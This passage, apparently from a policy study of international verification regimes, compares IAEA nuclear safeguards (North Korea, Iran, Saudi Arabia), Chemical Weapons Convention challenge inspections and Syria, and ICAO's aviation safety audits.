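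Material accounting works best on items that are easy to count, and is less reliable at a plant that processes material in bulk. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to one per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A state could in principle remove enough for a bomb without the loss standing out from measurement error. More frequent balances, cameras and process monitoring reduce the problem, but accounting alone cannot eliminate it.

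### The limits that states wrote in

Governments accepted all this on conditions, the most important of which restricts where inspectors can go. On routine inspections they have access "only to the strategic points" listed in the Subsidiary Arrangements, and to the accounting records. Strategic points are places where a measurement, a seal or a camera can track the flow of material, such as the entrance to a store. A state may also ask for a separate balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the process.

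Access and notice both depend on the type of visit:

| Type of visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the initial report, later changes, and transfers between countries | Locations where reports or inspections indicate nuclear material | One week; 24 hours for transfers |
| Routine | To check that reports, records and material agree | Strategic points and records | 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium above 5 per cent; one week elsewhere |
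| Special | To fill a gap when existing information is not enough | Further locations, in agreement with the state | As promptly as possible after consultation |
| Complementary access (Additional Protocol) | To check for undeclared material and resolve questions | Any place on a nuclear site, and some places beyond it | 24 hours; two hours if inspectors are already on the site |

The agency may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, though it must tell the state roughly when to expect them.

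States also have a say in who inspects them. The director general proposes each inspector by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. It can also object later. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede the inspections, the director general can refer them to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member governing body. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors working there. The safeguards agreement allowed this, although the withdrawal removed people who knew the enrichment plants well.

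The rules also cap inspection effort. For a plant using plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the amount of material in "effective kilograms" (its weight in kilograms, multiplied for enriched uranium by the square of the enrichment). The 440.9 kilograms in the example come to 440.9 × 0.6² = 158.7 effective kilograms, which gives 378 days. But the maximum for this class of plant is never less than 450 days, so 450 applies. If the same uranium were in a sealed store, the maximum would be 50 days. Within these limits, the agency must do no more inspection than effective safeguards require.

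Some material falls outside routine checks. Safeguards do not apply to mining and ore processing, and a state can ask for exemptions for small amounts, up to one kilogram of special fissionable material in total. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. It must tell the agency how much material it is taking out and promise not to make weapons with it. The agency gets no classified knowledge of the military activity and cannot inspect the material while that use continues. No country without nuclear weapons has yet used this exception for a submarine, and doing so would leave a large quantity of weapon-usable fuel uninspected for years.

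The five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have none of these duties under Article III. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, listing certain civilian facilities from which the agency picks a few to inspect. These inspections are a response to a complaint about fairness. In the 1960s, industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspection would burden their companies and expose their secrets while American and British competitors escaped it. The inspections cannot show that any of the five states is not making nuclear weapons, since the treaty does not forbid them to have such weapons.

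The United States later accepted an Additional Protocol on similar terms. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the set of papers sent to the Senate with the protocol, includes arrangements to protect information "of direct national security significance" and to manage inspectors' access to sites. So the countries with the most advanced nuclear programmes have accepted the least inspection, and have chosen most of it themselves.

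### When routine access is not enough: North Korea in 1993

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may seek a special inspection if information from the state and from routine inspections is inadequate. A special inspection can go beyond the places that routine inspections cover, but the agency and the state must consult first, and any wider access must be "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. If the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act before the dispute is settled.

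The Board can also report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no ..." of nuclear material. The Board does not have to prove that diversion occurred. It must take account of the assurance that inspections have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply more. But the state cannot contest the finding through arbitration, and under the Statute the Board decides such questions by a simple majority, with no vetoes.

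North Korea tested these provisions almost as soon as it accepted them. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over a longer period, which would have meant that North Korea had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, that appeared to store waste. Samples of that waste could have settled the question.

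In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military installations with no connection to its nuclear work. The Board backed the request and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

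The safeguards worked up to a point. Ordinary sampling caught a false declaration within months, and the request for a special inspection led to a clear refusal that other governments could see, where before there had been only a technical discrepancy. But the clause could not get inspectors into the site. A state may refuse inspection, even if that makes it look guilty, to keep inspectors from collecting the evidence.

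The episode also made special inspections harder to use. Romania had invited one in 1992, after the fall of its communist government, but since 1993 the agency has avoided demanding one from an unwilling state. Syria blocked further visits connected with a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, and the Board found it in non-compliance in 2011 without a special inspection. If an agency saves its strongest request for extreme cases, each use becomes a crisis, which gives governments more reason to avoid using it.

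### When a state stops routine access: Iran since 2025

Inspectors have lost much of their routine access in Iran, whereas in North Korea they wanted to go beyond it. Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war in June 2025. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation late that month under a law passed by its parliament, citing the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

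Iran has let inspectors return to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

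Neither side had changed its position by the Board's meeting in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told members the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors should check this material every month, so that means about seventeen missed checks. Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Associated Press reports that they were due to visit it on the day the 2025 strikes began, and that the IAEA still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

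Iran argues that conditions do not permit full safeguards, but it does not claim that it has left the treaty or that its safeguards agreement has ended. In November it affirmed its "firm commitment" to full safeguards once "the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, called safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible" after the Board's vote in September. In November he argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna called the Board's resolutions "ultra vires", meaning outside the Board's legal powers. It also argued that the Board could not address the root causes while the country Iran accuses of aggression was a member, according to Voice of Vienna's *Iran Says Nuclear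 Inspections Cannot Return to Normal* (2026).

Grossi and the four Western governments reply that the obligation continues. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", and the four governments cite him as saying that no current technical reason prevents inspectors from reaching the sites. In its November report, the agency urged Iran to consider "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and it has not insisted on an immediate return to normal.

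Iran has the weaker case on the texts. Under the model agreement, if a state concludes that "unusual circumstances" require more limits on access, it and the agency must "promptly make arrangements" that still let the agency do its job. An air attack surely counts as unusual circumstances, but the clause supports a delay, a restricted route or remote monitoring, and it is hard to read it as permission to refuse access for seventeen months. Similarly, under general treaty law, a temporary impossibility can at most suspend an obligation while it lasts. Impossibility also cannot explain why Iran has not sent updated reports on its material, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. As for the law that Iran's parliament passed, the judges in the *Wimbledon* case had already held that a state's domestic orders do not override its treaty duties.

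The threshold for a report is low and the agency plainly cannot verify the stock, which weakens the claim that the Board exceeded its powers. Iran's argument about cause and effect also has a timing problem. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That dispute grew out of an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association instead dates a non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the denied access. Iran's argument would be a serious answer to a finding based on denied access, but it could not explain one made before the attacks.

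Iran's practical grievance is stronger than its legal one. An attacker could use an accurate report of the uranium's location to choose targets. The IAEA must protect confidential information, but Iran has little reason to trust that promise with its remaining sites while the United States threatens more strikes and, as Iran complained in November, offers up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports inspections, calls the 2025 strikes illegal. INFCIRC/153 has no provision for an attack on a site under inspection and gives the attacked state no remedy.

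Routine inspection rests on the assumption that opening its sites makes a state safer, or at least no less safe. When a government stops believing this, it keeps inspectors out even though it is still legally required to admit them. The inspectors' information also goes out of date. If someone has moved material while no camera was running, inspectors who return must reconstruct the account of it from records that the state controls. A drafter could reduce the damage with a clause for attacks and wars, which might require written reports to continue, set dates for reviewing any restriction, and allow remote checks until visits are safe. The clause would not make an unwilling government cooperate, but it would reduce disputes about what cooperation requires.

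### Extra access without the protocol: Saudi Arabia in 2026

Saudi Arabia is negotiating from the opposite position, because accepting inspection can help it get something it wants. In July 2026 it reached an agreement with the United States on civil nuclear power that would let it enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. Non-proliferation groups criticised the planned deal because it does not require the Additional Protocol. In September Grossi said that Saudi Arabia was preparing to accept additional monitoring through its own agreement with the IAEA (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). The new powers would cover uranium conversion, enrichment and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Grossi called them "very, very similar" to those in a protocol but gave no details, and the Board had not yet seen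 a text.

According to *Saudi Arabia could give UN nuclear watchdog greater inspection powers* (Martin, 2026), the offer is part of an effort to get the American deal approved and answer its critics. The IAEA's Statute is based on the same exchange of access for supply, but the supplier is now a state. Saudi Arabia has the most reason to make concessions before the deal is approved, so Washington and the agency would be wise to settle the wording before then. They will have less to offer in exchange once the reactors and the enrichment plant exist.

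The arrangement's value depends on what "similar" covers. Extra monitoring of an enrichment plant would be useful, particularly as the deal is expected to allow enrichment to nearly 20 per cent. The IAEA's detection time shortens from a year to a month just above that level, although most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done by then. But Iraq showed that the danger may lie outside the plants a state declares. If the Saudi terms give inspectors better access to declared enrichment but no right to take samples elsewhere, they will leave out the part of the protocol that states added because of Iraq.

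One advantage of a tailored agreement is that it may last longer. Iran applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it from 2016 to 2021, as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped after the deal broke down. If Saudi Arabia writes its extra duties into the safeguards agreement itself, it will need the IAEA's consent to remove them, because INFCIRC/153 requires both parties to agree to any amendment. If it puts them in a side letter or describes them as voluntary, it can end them when its relations with Washington change. A tailored agreement would also make other negotiations harder, because the next country that wants an enrichment plant can ask for the Saudi terms instead of the full protocol.

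## Providing for inspection on suspicion: the Chemical Weapons Convention

North Korea could keep inspectors away from two suspected waste sites in 1993 because an IAEA special inspection needs the state's agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January of that year and took effect in 1997, has no such condition. It bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Its Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member demand an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory, declared or not. No other global treaty in force gives inspectors a stronger right of access on suspicion, but no member has used it in almost thirty years.

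### How industry came in, and what routine inspections cover

The treaty had to cover private factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is also used to make plastics. Inspections could expose chemical companies' trade secrets, so governments brought the companies into the negotiations. In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where industry representatives backed a ban and offered to help make it work. Around the same time, governments ran trial inspections at working plants to learn how much an inspector could check without exposing trade secrets. American manufacturers later urged the Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because members must restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

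Routine inspections cover only part of what the treaty bans. Under the convention, almost any toxic chemical, including one not yet invented, is a weapon if held for a purpose the treaty does not permit. Inspectors cannot monitor all of these chemicals, so, as the Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains, the negotiators built routine checks around three lists, or schedules, of chemicals with a military history. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and ingredients with no significant commercial use, while chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 have more civilian uses. Governments declare the plants that handle these chemicals above set amounts, along with larger plants that make other organic chemicals, and the OPCW chooses which to visit.

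| Inspection | Where | What starts it | Minimum notice | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, Schedule 2 | Declared plants | OPCW's selection | 48 hours before reaching the plant | 96 hours |
| Routine, Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals | Declared plants | OPCW's selection | 120 hours before reaching the plant | 24 hours |
| Challenge | Any location | Another member's request | 12 hours before reaching the country | 84 hours |

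Nuclear inspectors can account for a country's nuclear material to the kilogram, but chemical inspectors mostly cannot do the same for chemicals. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and then spent 13 years on the OPCW's staff, describes their routine work in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) as closer to risk assessment and spot checks. Inspectors do, however, count declared weapons awaiting destruction. By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections, and successive review conferences had called the system dependable. But spot checks at declared plants cannot find undeclared ones, so the negotiators added challenge inspections for that purpose.

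### From the request to the Council's vote

A state that suspects a breach should, where possible, first ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within ten days. But Article IX uses "should" rather than "shall", so the accuser may skip this step. It sends its request for an inspection to the OPCW's director general and the 41-member Executive Council at the same time. The request names the country, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the director general has to pass it on, which preserves some surprise.

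The treaty then gives the Council 12 hours to stop the inspection (Trapp's summary gives 24). The Council may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, and only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the suspect may take part. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or are absent. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary case. The experts noted that many Council representatives worked in Brussels rather than The Hague, where the OPCW sits, and might not arrive in time to vote.

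The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite rule. It is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified. An on-site inspection would need at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51 within 96 hours of the request. A member's absence would therefore have the same effect as a vote against inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it has the same effect as a vote for one. Since governments often prefer not to take sides, the choice between requiring votes to approve an inspection and requiring votes to block it may matter more to a drafter than the exact size of the majority.

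### Arrival, perimeter and report

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which sets the remaining time limits. The right-hand column below shows a case in which the request and the notice go out at 08:00 on a Monday, the team reaches the country 12 hours later, and the suspected state uses all the time it is allowed.

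| Time limit | What happens | Slowest lawful case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | Director general confirms receipt | Monday 09:00 |
| 12 hours after the Council gets the request | Council's last chance to stop the inspection | Monday 20:00 |
| At least 12 hours after notice | Team arrives at the point of entry | Monday 20:00 |
| 12 hours after arrival | State starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Tuesday 08:00 |
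| 24 hours after arrival | State accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | Tuesday 20:00 |
| 36 hours after arrival | Team reaches the site's perimeter | Wednesday 08:00 |
| 72 hours after reaching it | Talks on the perimeter end | Saturday 08:00 |
| 108 hours after arrival | Inspectors get inside | Saturday 08:00 |
| 84 hours of inspection | Team leaves, unless the state agrees to more time | The next Tuesday, 20:00 |
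| 72 hours after the team's return | Preliminary report | |
| 20 days after the inspection | Draft final report goes to the inspected state | |
| 30 days after the inspection | Final report | |

The often-quoted 12 hours' notice is therefore notice of the team's arrival in the country, and inspectors might not get inside the site until five days after it is given.

Agreeing on the perimeter, the line around the area under inspection, can take much of that time. The accuser must draw it at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The suspected state can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. If the two sides cannot agree, the suspected state's line becomes final. Tucker's experts saw two reasons for a state to enlarge the area. A bigger site keeps the inspectors' instruments away from sensitive buildings at first,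 and it has more places to hide things.

Inspectors can start work outside the site while the talks go on. In a band up to 50 metres wide, they may take air, soil and waste-water samples, film the exits and check goods vehicles that leave. They may not search people or personal cars. When dozens of vehicles left at a shift change during one trial inspection at a commercial plant, the inspectors concentrated on large trucks and tankers. The suspected state has no duty to record departures until 12 hours after the team arrives, which can be a full day after it learned of the inspection. Tucker reports that the OPCW considers a state's monitoring of its own exits "utterly lacking in credibility".

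A guilty state could use five days to remove documents and shells, but reactors, pipework and contaminated soil would be harder to remove, so the delay weakens the inspection without making it useless. The time limits are much shorter at most declared sites, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival and the briefing and planning before entry can take no more than three hours. The longest delays apply to undeclared sites, where a government would be more likely to hide a weapons programme. Some of the delay has an innocent purpose, since officials may need time to find out who owns a site and to secure military or commercial secrets.

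No inspector may be a national of the accusing or the suspected state. The accusing state may send an observer. The suspected state may refuse to admit the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. In one British exercise, the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect, and the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer called a press conference and accused the hosts of hiding information.

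Once inside, the team has three and a half days. The OPCW's staff told the workshop's organisers to expect no more than about seven samples in that time. The team's final report sets out the facts and describes how much access and cooperation it received. The Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, the Council may ask it to pay some of the cost.

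### Managed access

The suspected state must let inspectors in, but it can restrict what they see. Managed access means entry under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The techniques listed in Part X include removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and switching off instruments that display data. The state can also ask that laboratory tests show only whether a listed chemical is present. It can limit inspectors to a set share of the buildings, or of the rooms in a building, which they pick at random. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into part of a site.

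A state that restricts inspectors must still allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. The United States has added conditions in domestic law. A state may also take measures to protect national security, but it may not use any of these grounds to conceal a breach. If it keeps something back, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. At a pilot plant with a secret new process, the team could wait at the door while one inspector walks through to check for weapons. British officials ran trial inspections at their own government's sites and concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

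The treaty is less clear about what happens when the two sides disagree. Tucker's summary states that a host can use a technique only if the team agrees. Part X requires the two sides to negotiate access, but it also gives the host a right to protect sensitive installations and names no one to settle the dispute. The team's main leverage is its report, in which it can describe what the host withheld.

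Restricting inspectors to a random selection of rooms can cause them to miss forbidden work. In the workshop's imaginary case, the host let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If the forbidden work is in one room, they have a one-in-three chance of entering it. If it is spread over three, they have about a three-in-four chance of entering at least one. The experts thought the method suited rows of identical storage bunkers better than a laboratory where every room is different. Several wanted the team to walk through with all the doors open before choosing its five rooms.

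Restricted chemical tests have a similar weakness. At the strictest setting, the software on the inspectors' equipment reports only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present. The analyst cannot see which chemical it is or tell whether the machine is working properly, and an agent on none of the lists will not appear. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was unlisted at the time, though members have since changed the lists. The experts suggested running full tests while the host's officials watch.

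### Why no state has asked for one

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Governments rarely explain publicly why they didn't use a right, so the explanations below rest mostly on the judgement of people who have worked with the treaty.

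One explanation is fear of retaliation in kind. A state that requests an inspection of a rival's military base may soon face one at its own. Most members have few military secrets, so this fear cannot explain why all of them have held back. But the few states with the satellites and agents to spot a hidden weapons plant also tend to have the most sensitive sites. Managed access should reduce the fear, and would reduce it much more if governments trusted it fully.

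The risk of a failed accusation probably explains more. To make its case, the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. It then waits up to five days while the suspect prepares, and the inspectors may find nothing. Tucker's experts doubted that a guilty state would ever let a team into a building full of chemical shells, because refusing entry would do it less political harm than getting caught. They thought the most an inspection could realistically find was a "whiff of cordite", meaning a pattern of oddities short of proof. The suspect could present such a result as proof that it had complied. The problem gets worse with disuse, because each year without an inspection raises expectations of the first one. By 2002, five years after the convention took effect, the experts already considered the first inspection overdue.

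Powerful allies can help a suspected state more after a challenge inspection than before it. No member can veto the inspection, and stopping it would take 31 votes in the Council. Once the report is in, Trapp reads the convention as letting the Council decide whether the state has complied, by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. Fourteen members can therefore prevent a finding by withholding their votes. Beyond the OPCW, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any UN penalty. A government that expects allies to block a finding or a penalty has little reason to accept the drawbacks of requesting an inspection.

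Quieter methods than inspection have often been enough. Trapp finds that bilateral talks and technical help worked reasonably well, if slowly, for matters such as late declarations. Many governments would be insulted by an inspection request made without prior talks, although talking first gives a guilty state time to remove evidence. Even after the Salisbury poisoning, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical had been used. It alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally raised it as a case of non-compliance. In September 2026 Russia's ambassador to the OPCW said that talks about a visit by its experts were continuing but had many political aspects, according to *Россия продолжает диалог с ОЗХО по визиту экспертов, заявил постпред* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. Consultation explains why members don't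 request inspections over minor problems, but not why they hold back when talks have failed for years, and Syria became the hardest case to explain.

### What members did in Syria instead

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of Western military strikes. A joint OPCW-UN mission eliminated its declared stockpile in about a year. But by 2014 there were new reports of attacks with toxic chemicals and growing concern that Syria had not declared everything.

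Members also had a stronger power than Article IX gave them. When the Council approved the destruction plan in 2013, it told the OPCW's staff to inspect any further site that a member identified as part of the weapons programme. The director general could decline if a visit seemed unwarranted, and consultations could settle the matter first, but the Council could not stop an inspection. According to Trapp, no member ever used this power, which weakens any explanation of why members held back that is based on the Council's vote. Trapp thinks members feared the political risks and the damage that a botched first use would do to the formal procedures.

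The director general instead set up two teams with the Syrian government's consent. The Fact-Finding Mission examined whether attacks had taken place, and the Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in what Syria had declared. With that consent the teams could enter a country at war, but they depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Members had never negotiated the teams' terms of reference or a standard of proof. Syria and Russia exploited this when they disputed the mission's report on a chlorine attack in Douma on 7 April 2018 and challenged the mission's choice of witnesses, laboratories and procedures.

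The United States and its allies had bombed Syrian sites a week after that attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection, unlike the bombing, could have tested whether the targets had anything to do with chemical weapons. But Russian forces were working alongside Syria's, and Syria might have refused, though a refusal would at least have put a clear breach on record.

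The Fact-Finding Mission could report whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible. From 2015 a separate UN and OPCW team assigned blame, including to the Syrian armed forces, until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those behind attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast and received 77 per cent, although only 82 of the 152 states attending voted for it.

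Some members objected that the vote effectively amended the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's role. A similar argument defeated the World Health Organization in 1996, when judges held that a majority vote could not add to an organisation's powers. The OPCW had a stronger case because the convention's procedure for investigating alleged use already provides for collecting information that may help to identify where the weapons came from, and identifying the attacker goes only a little further. The staff also only gather the evidence, and member states still judge it.

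The new team's first report, in April 2020, found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). That July the Council asked Syria to declare its remaining weapons and production sites and to settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria later had to meet these conditions to end its suspension, according to an American statement carried by HSToday.

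On 21 April 2021, OPCW members voted to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the organisation. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021) notes that the OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights. The penalty came four years after the Lataminah attack, and Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it "largely symbolic".

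Access improved only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities opened undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026) reports that the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

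The discoveries confirm that Syria's declaration was incomplete throughout the years when inspectors worked there by consent. A challenge inspection might not have found the weapons, since the accusing country would first have had to know where to send inspectors. But inspection by consent did not find them either, and it gave Assad's government a say in how the investigators worked.

The government in Damascus now cooperates with the OPCW, but the OPCW has too little money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share, and that it might have to pause the destruction work in Syria. In 2002, Tucker's workshop had assumed that a challenge inspection would take money from routine inspections, because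 the OPCW had no separate fund for it. A drafter who wants inspectors to be able to leave at 12 hours' notice would be wise to set up such a fund in advance.

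## Auditing governments instead of sites: civil aviation

ICAO's auditors mainly visit national aviation authorities, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors go to the sites that hold dangerous material. The auditors check whether each authority can supervise its country's airlines, pilots and airports. The authority, not ICAO, licenses the airlines and aircraft. This lets a small staff cover 193 countries and leaves each government in charge of its own industry.

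### Sovereignty over airspace

Delegates signed the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, in December 1944. Its first article recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory" (PacLII, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944). An airline therefore needs a foreign government's permission to run a scheduled service into that country.

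But if every government used its sovereignty to test every visiting aircraft and pilot, an airline with routes to thirty countries would need thirty sets of certificates. Article 33 avoids this through mutual recognition. When a Thai aircraft lands in Tokyo, Japan must accept Thailand's certificate that the aircraft is fit to fly, provided that Thailand's requirements are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. Article 33 does not specify who decides whether a country's requirements meet those standards, so in practice each government makes its own judgment about the others.

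### Standards that bind unless a state gives notice

Under Article 37, states commit to making their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards to help them. The standards fill 19 annexes, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. ICAO's Council, a governing body of member states elected by the full Assembly, adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect after at least three months, without any parliament having to ratify it, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. The Council has 40 seats and ICAO has 193 member states, so 27 governments can adopt a standard that 97 would have to reject to block.

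Changing the treaty itself is far slower. The Assembly approved an amendment in 2016 to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40, but it did not enter into force until 12 June 2026, according to ATC News' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026). The previous enlargement, from 33 seats to 36, was also still awaiting ratifications a decade after its adoption, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

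States accept such quick rule-making because they can opt out. Under Article 38, a government that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately. If the Council has amended an existing standard, the government has 60 days to give notice. The Council then tells every other member. A government that does nothing is expected to comply.

If a state opts out, other governments may refuse to recognise certificates it issues under weaker rules. States can opt out everywhere except over the high seas, where nobody has sovereignty and ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

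The system depends on governments reporting their differences honestly. An understaffed regulator may not know that its practice differs from the standard, and one that does know has little reason to report it. For its first fifty years, ICAO had no regular way to check for unreported differences.

### Penalties that exist mostly on paper

The convention does provide for settling disputes and imposing penalties. Under Article 84, if two states disagree about what the treaty means and cannot settle it by negotiation, either can ask the Council to decide. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or to an arbitration tribunal.

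If an airline does not comply with a final decision, Article 87 obliges every member to keep that airline out of its airspace. This is a severe penalty, because an international airline cannot operate without access to other countries' airspace. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend a defaulting state's votes in both the Assembly and the Council.

These articles had little effect for decades, because the Council did not decide a dispute on its merits until 2025. Earlier cases were settled or lapsed. The articles were also poorly suited to safety problems. A government would have to bring a formal case against another over, say, a shortage of qualified inspectors, and few would risk the quarrel.

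### How audits became universal

By the early 1990s, governments were worried that some countries' aviation regulators did little actual oversight. The United States began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, after an Avianca flight from Colombia ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. At ICAO's Assembly the same year, delegates said some members appeared unable to carry out their oversight duties, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*.

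ICAO started in 1996 by assessing only the governments that asked, and it kept the results confidential. Like the Additional Protocol in nuclear safeguards, this system was weak because governments could choose not to take part.

In 1998 the Assembly adopted Resolution A32-11, which directed ICAO to conduct "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized safety audits" of all members, as ICAO later summarised it. An Assembly resolution can direct ICAO's staff, but it cannot oblige a government to let them in, and the convention has no article on audits. The resolution therefore urged each state to sign a memorandum of understanding with ICAO, and it recalled that ICAO should fully respect the principle of sovereignty. The audits are mandatory in that every state is expected to host them, but each audit still requires that state's consent. Warwick, a journalist who reported on the meeting,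 therefore overstated the change in writing that it gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers.

The memorandum sets out what each side will do. The government supplies information, opens its records and makes its officials available. It later submits a plan to correct any problems the auditors found. Auditors may also visit an airline or an airport, but they do so to see how well the regulator supervises it.

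The first audits, from 1999, covered only pilots' licences, the operation of aircraft and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to all the safety-related annexes. In the cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member to host at least one. It then moved to continuous monitoring, in which states update their information online and ICAO chooses where to send a team partly by risk.

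The pace has since slowed. By ICAO's count, the programme carried out 97 activities from 2022 to 2024, including workshops and reviews that involved no visit. ICAO postponed another ten at the request of the states concerned. Even if all 97 had been full audits, reaching all 193 members at that rate would take six years. Money is part of the difficulty, as at the OPCW. ICAO expects the programme to need voluntary contributions on top of its regular budget, and it asks governments to nominate people to serve as auditors.

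### What the auditors score

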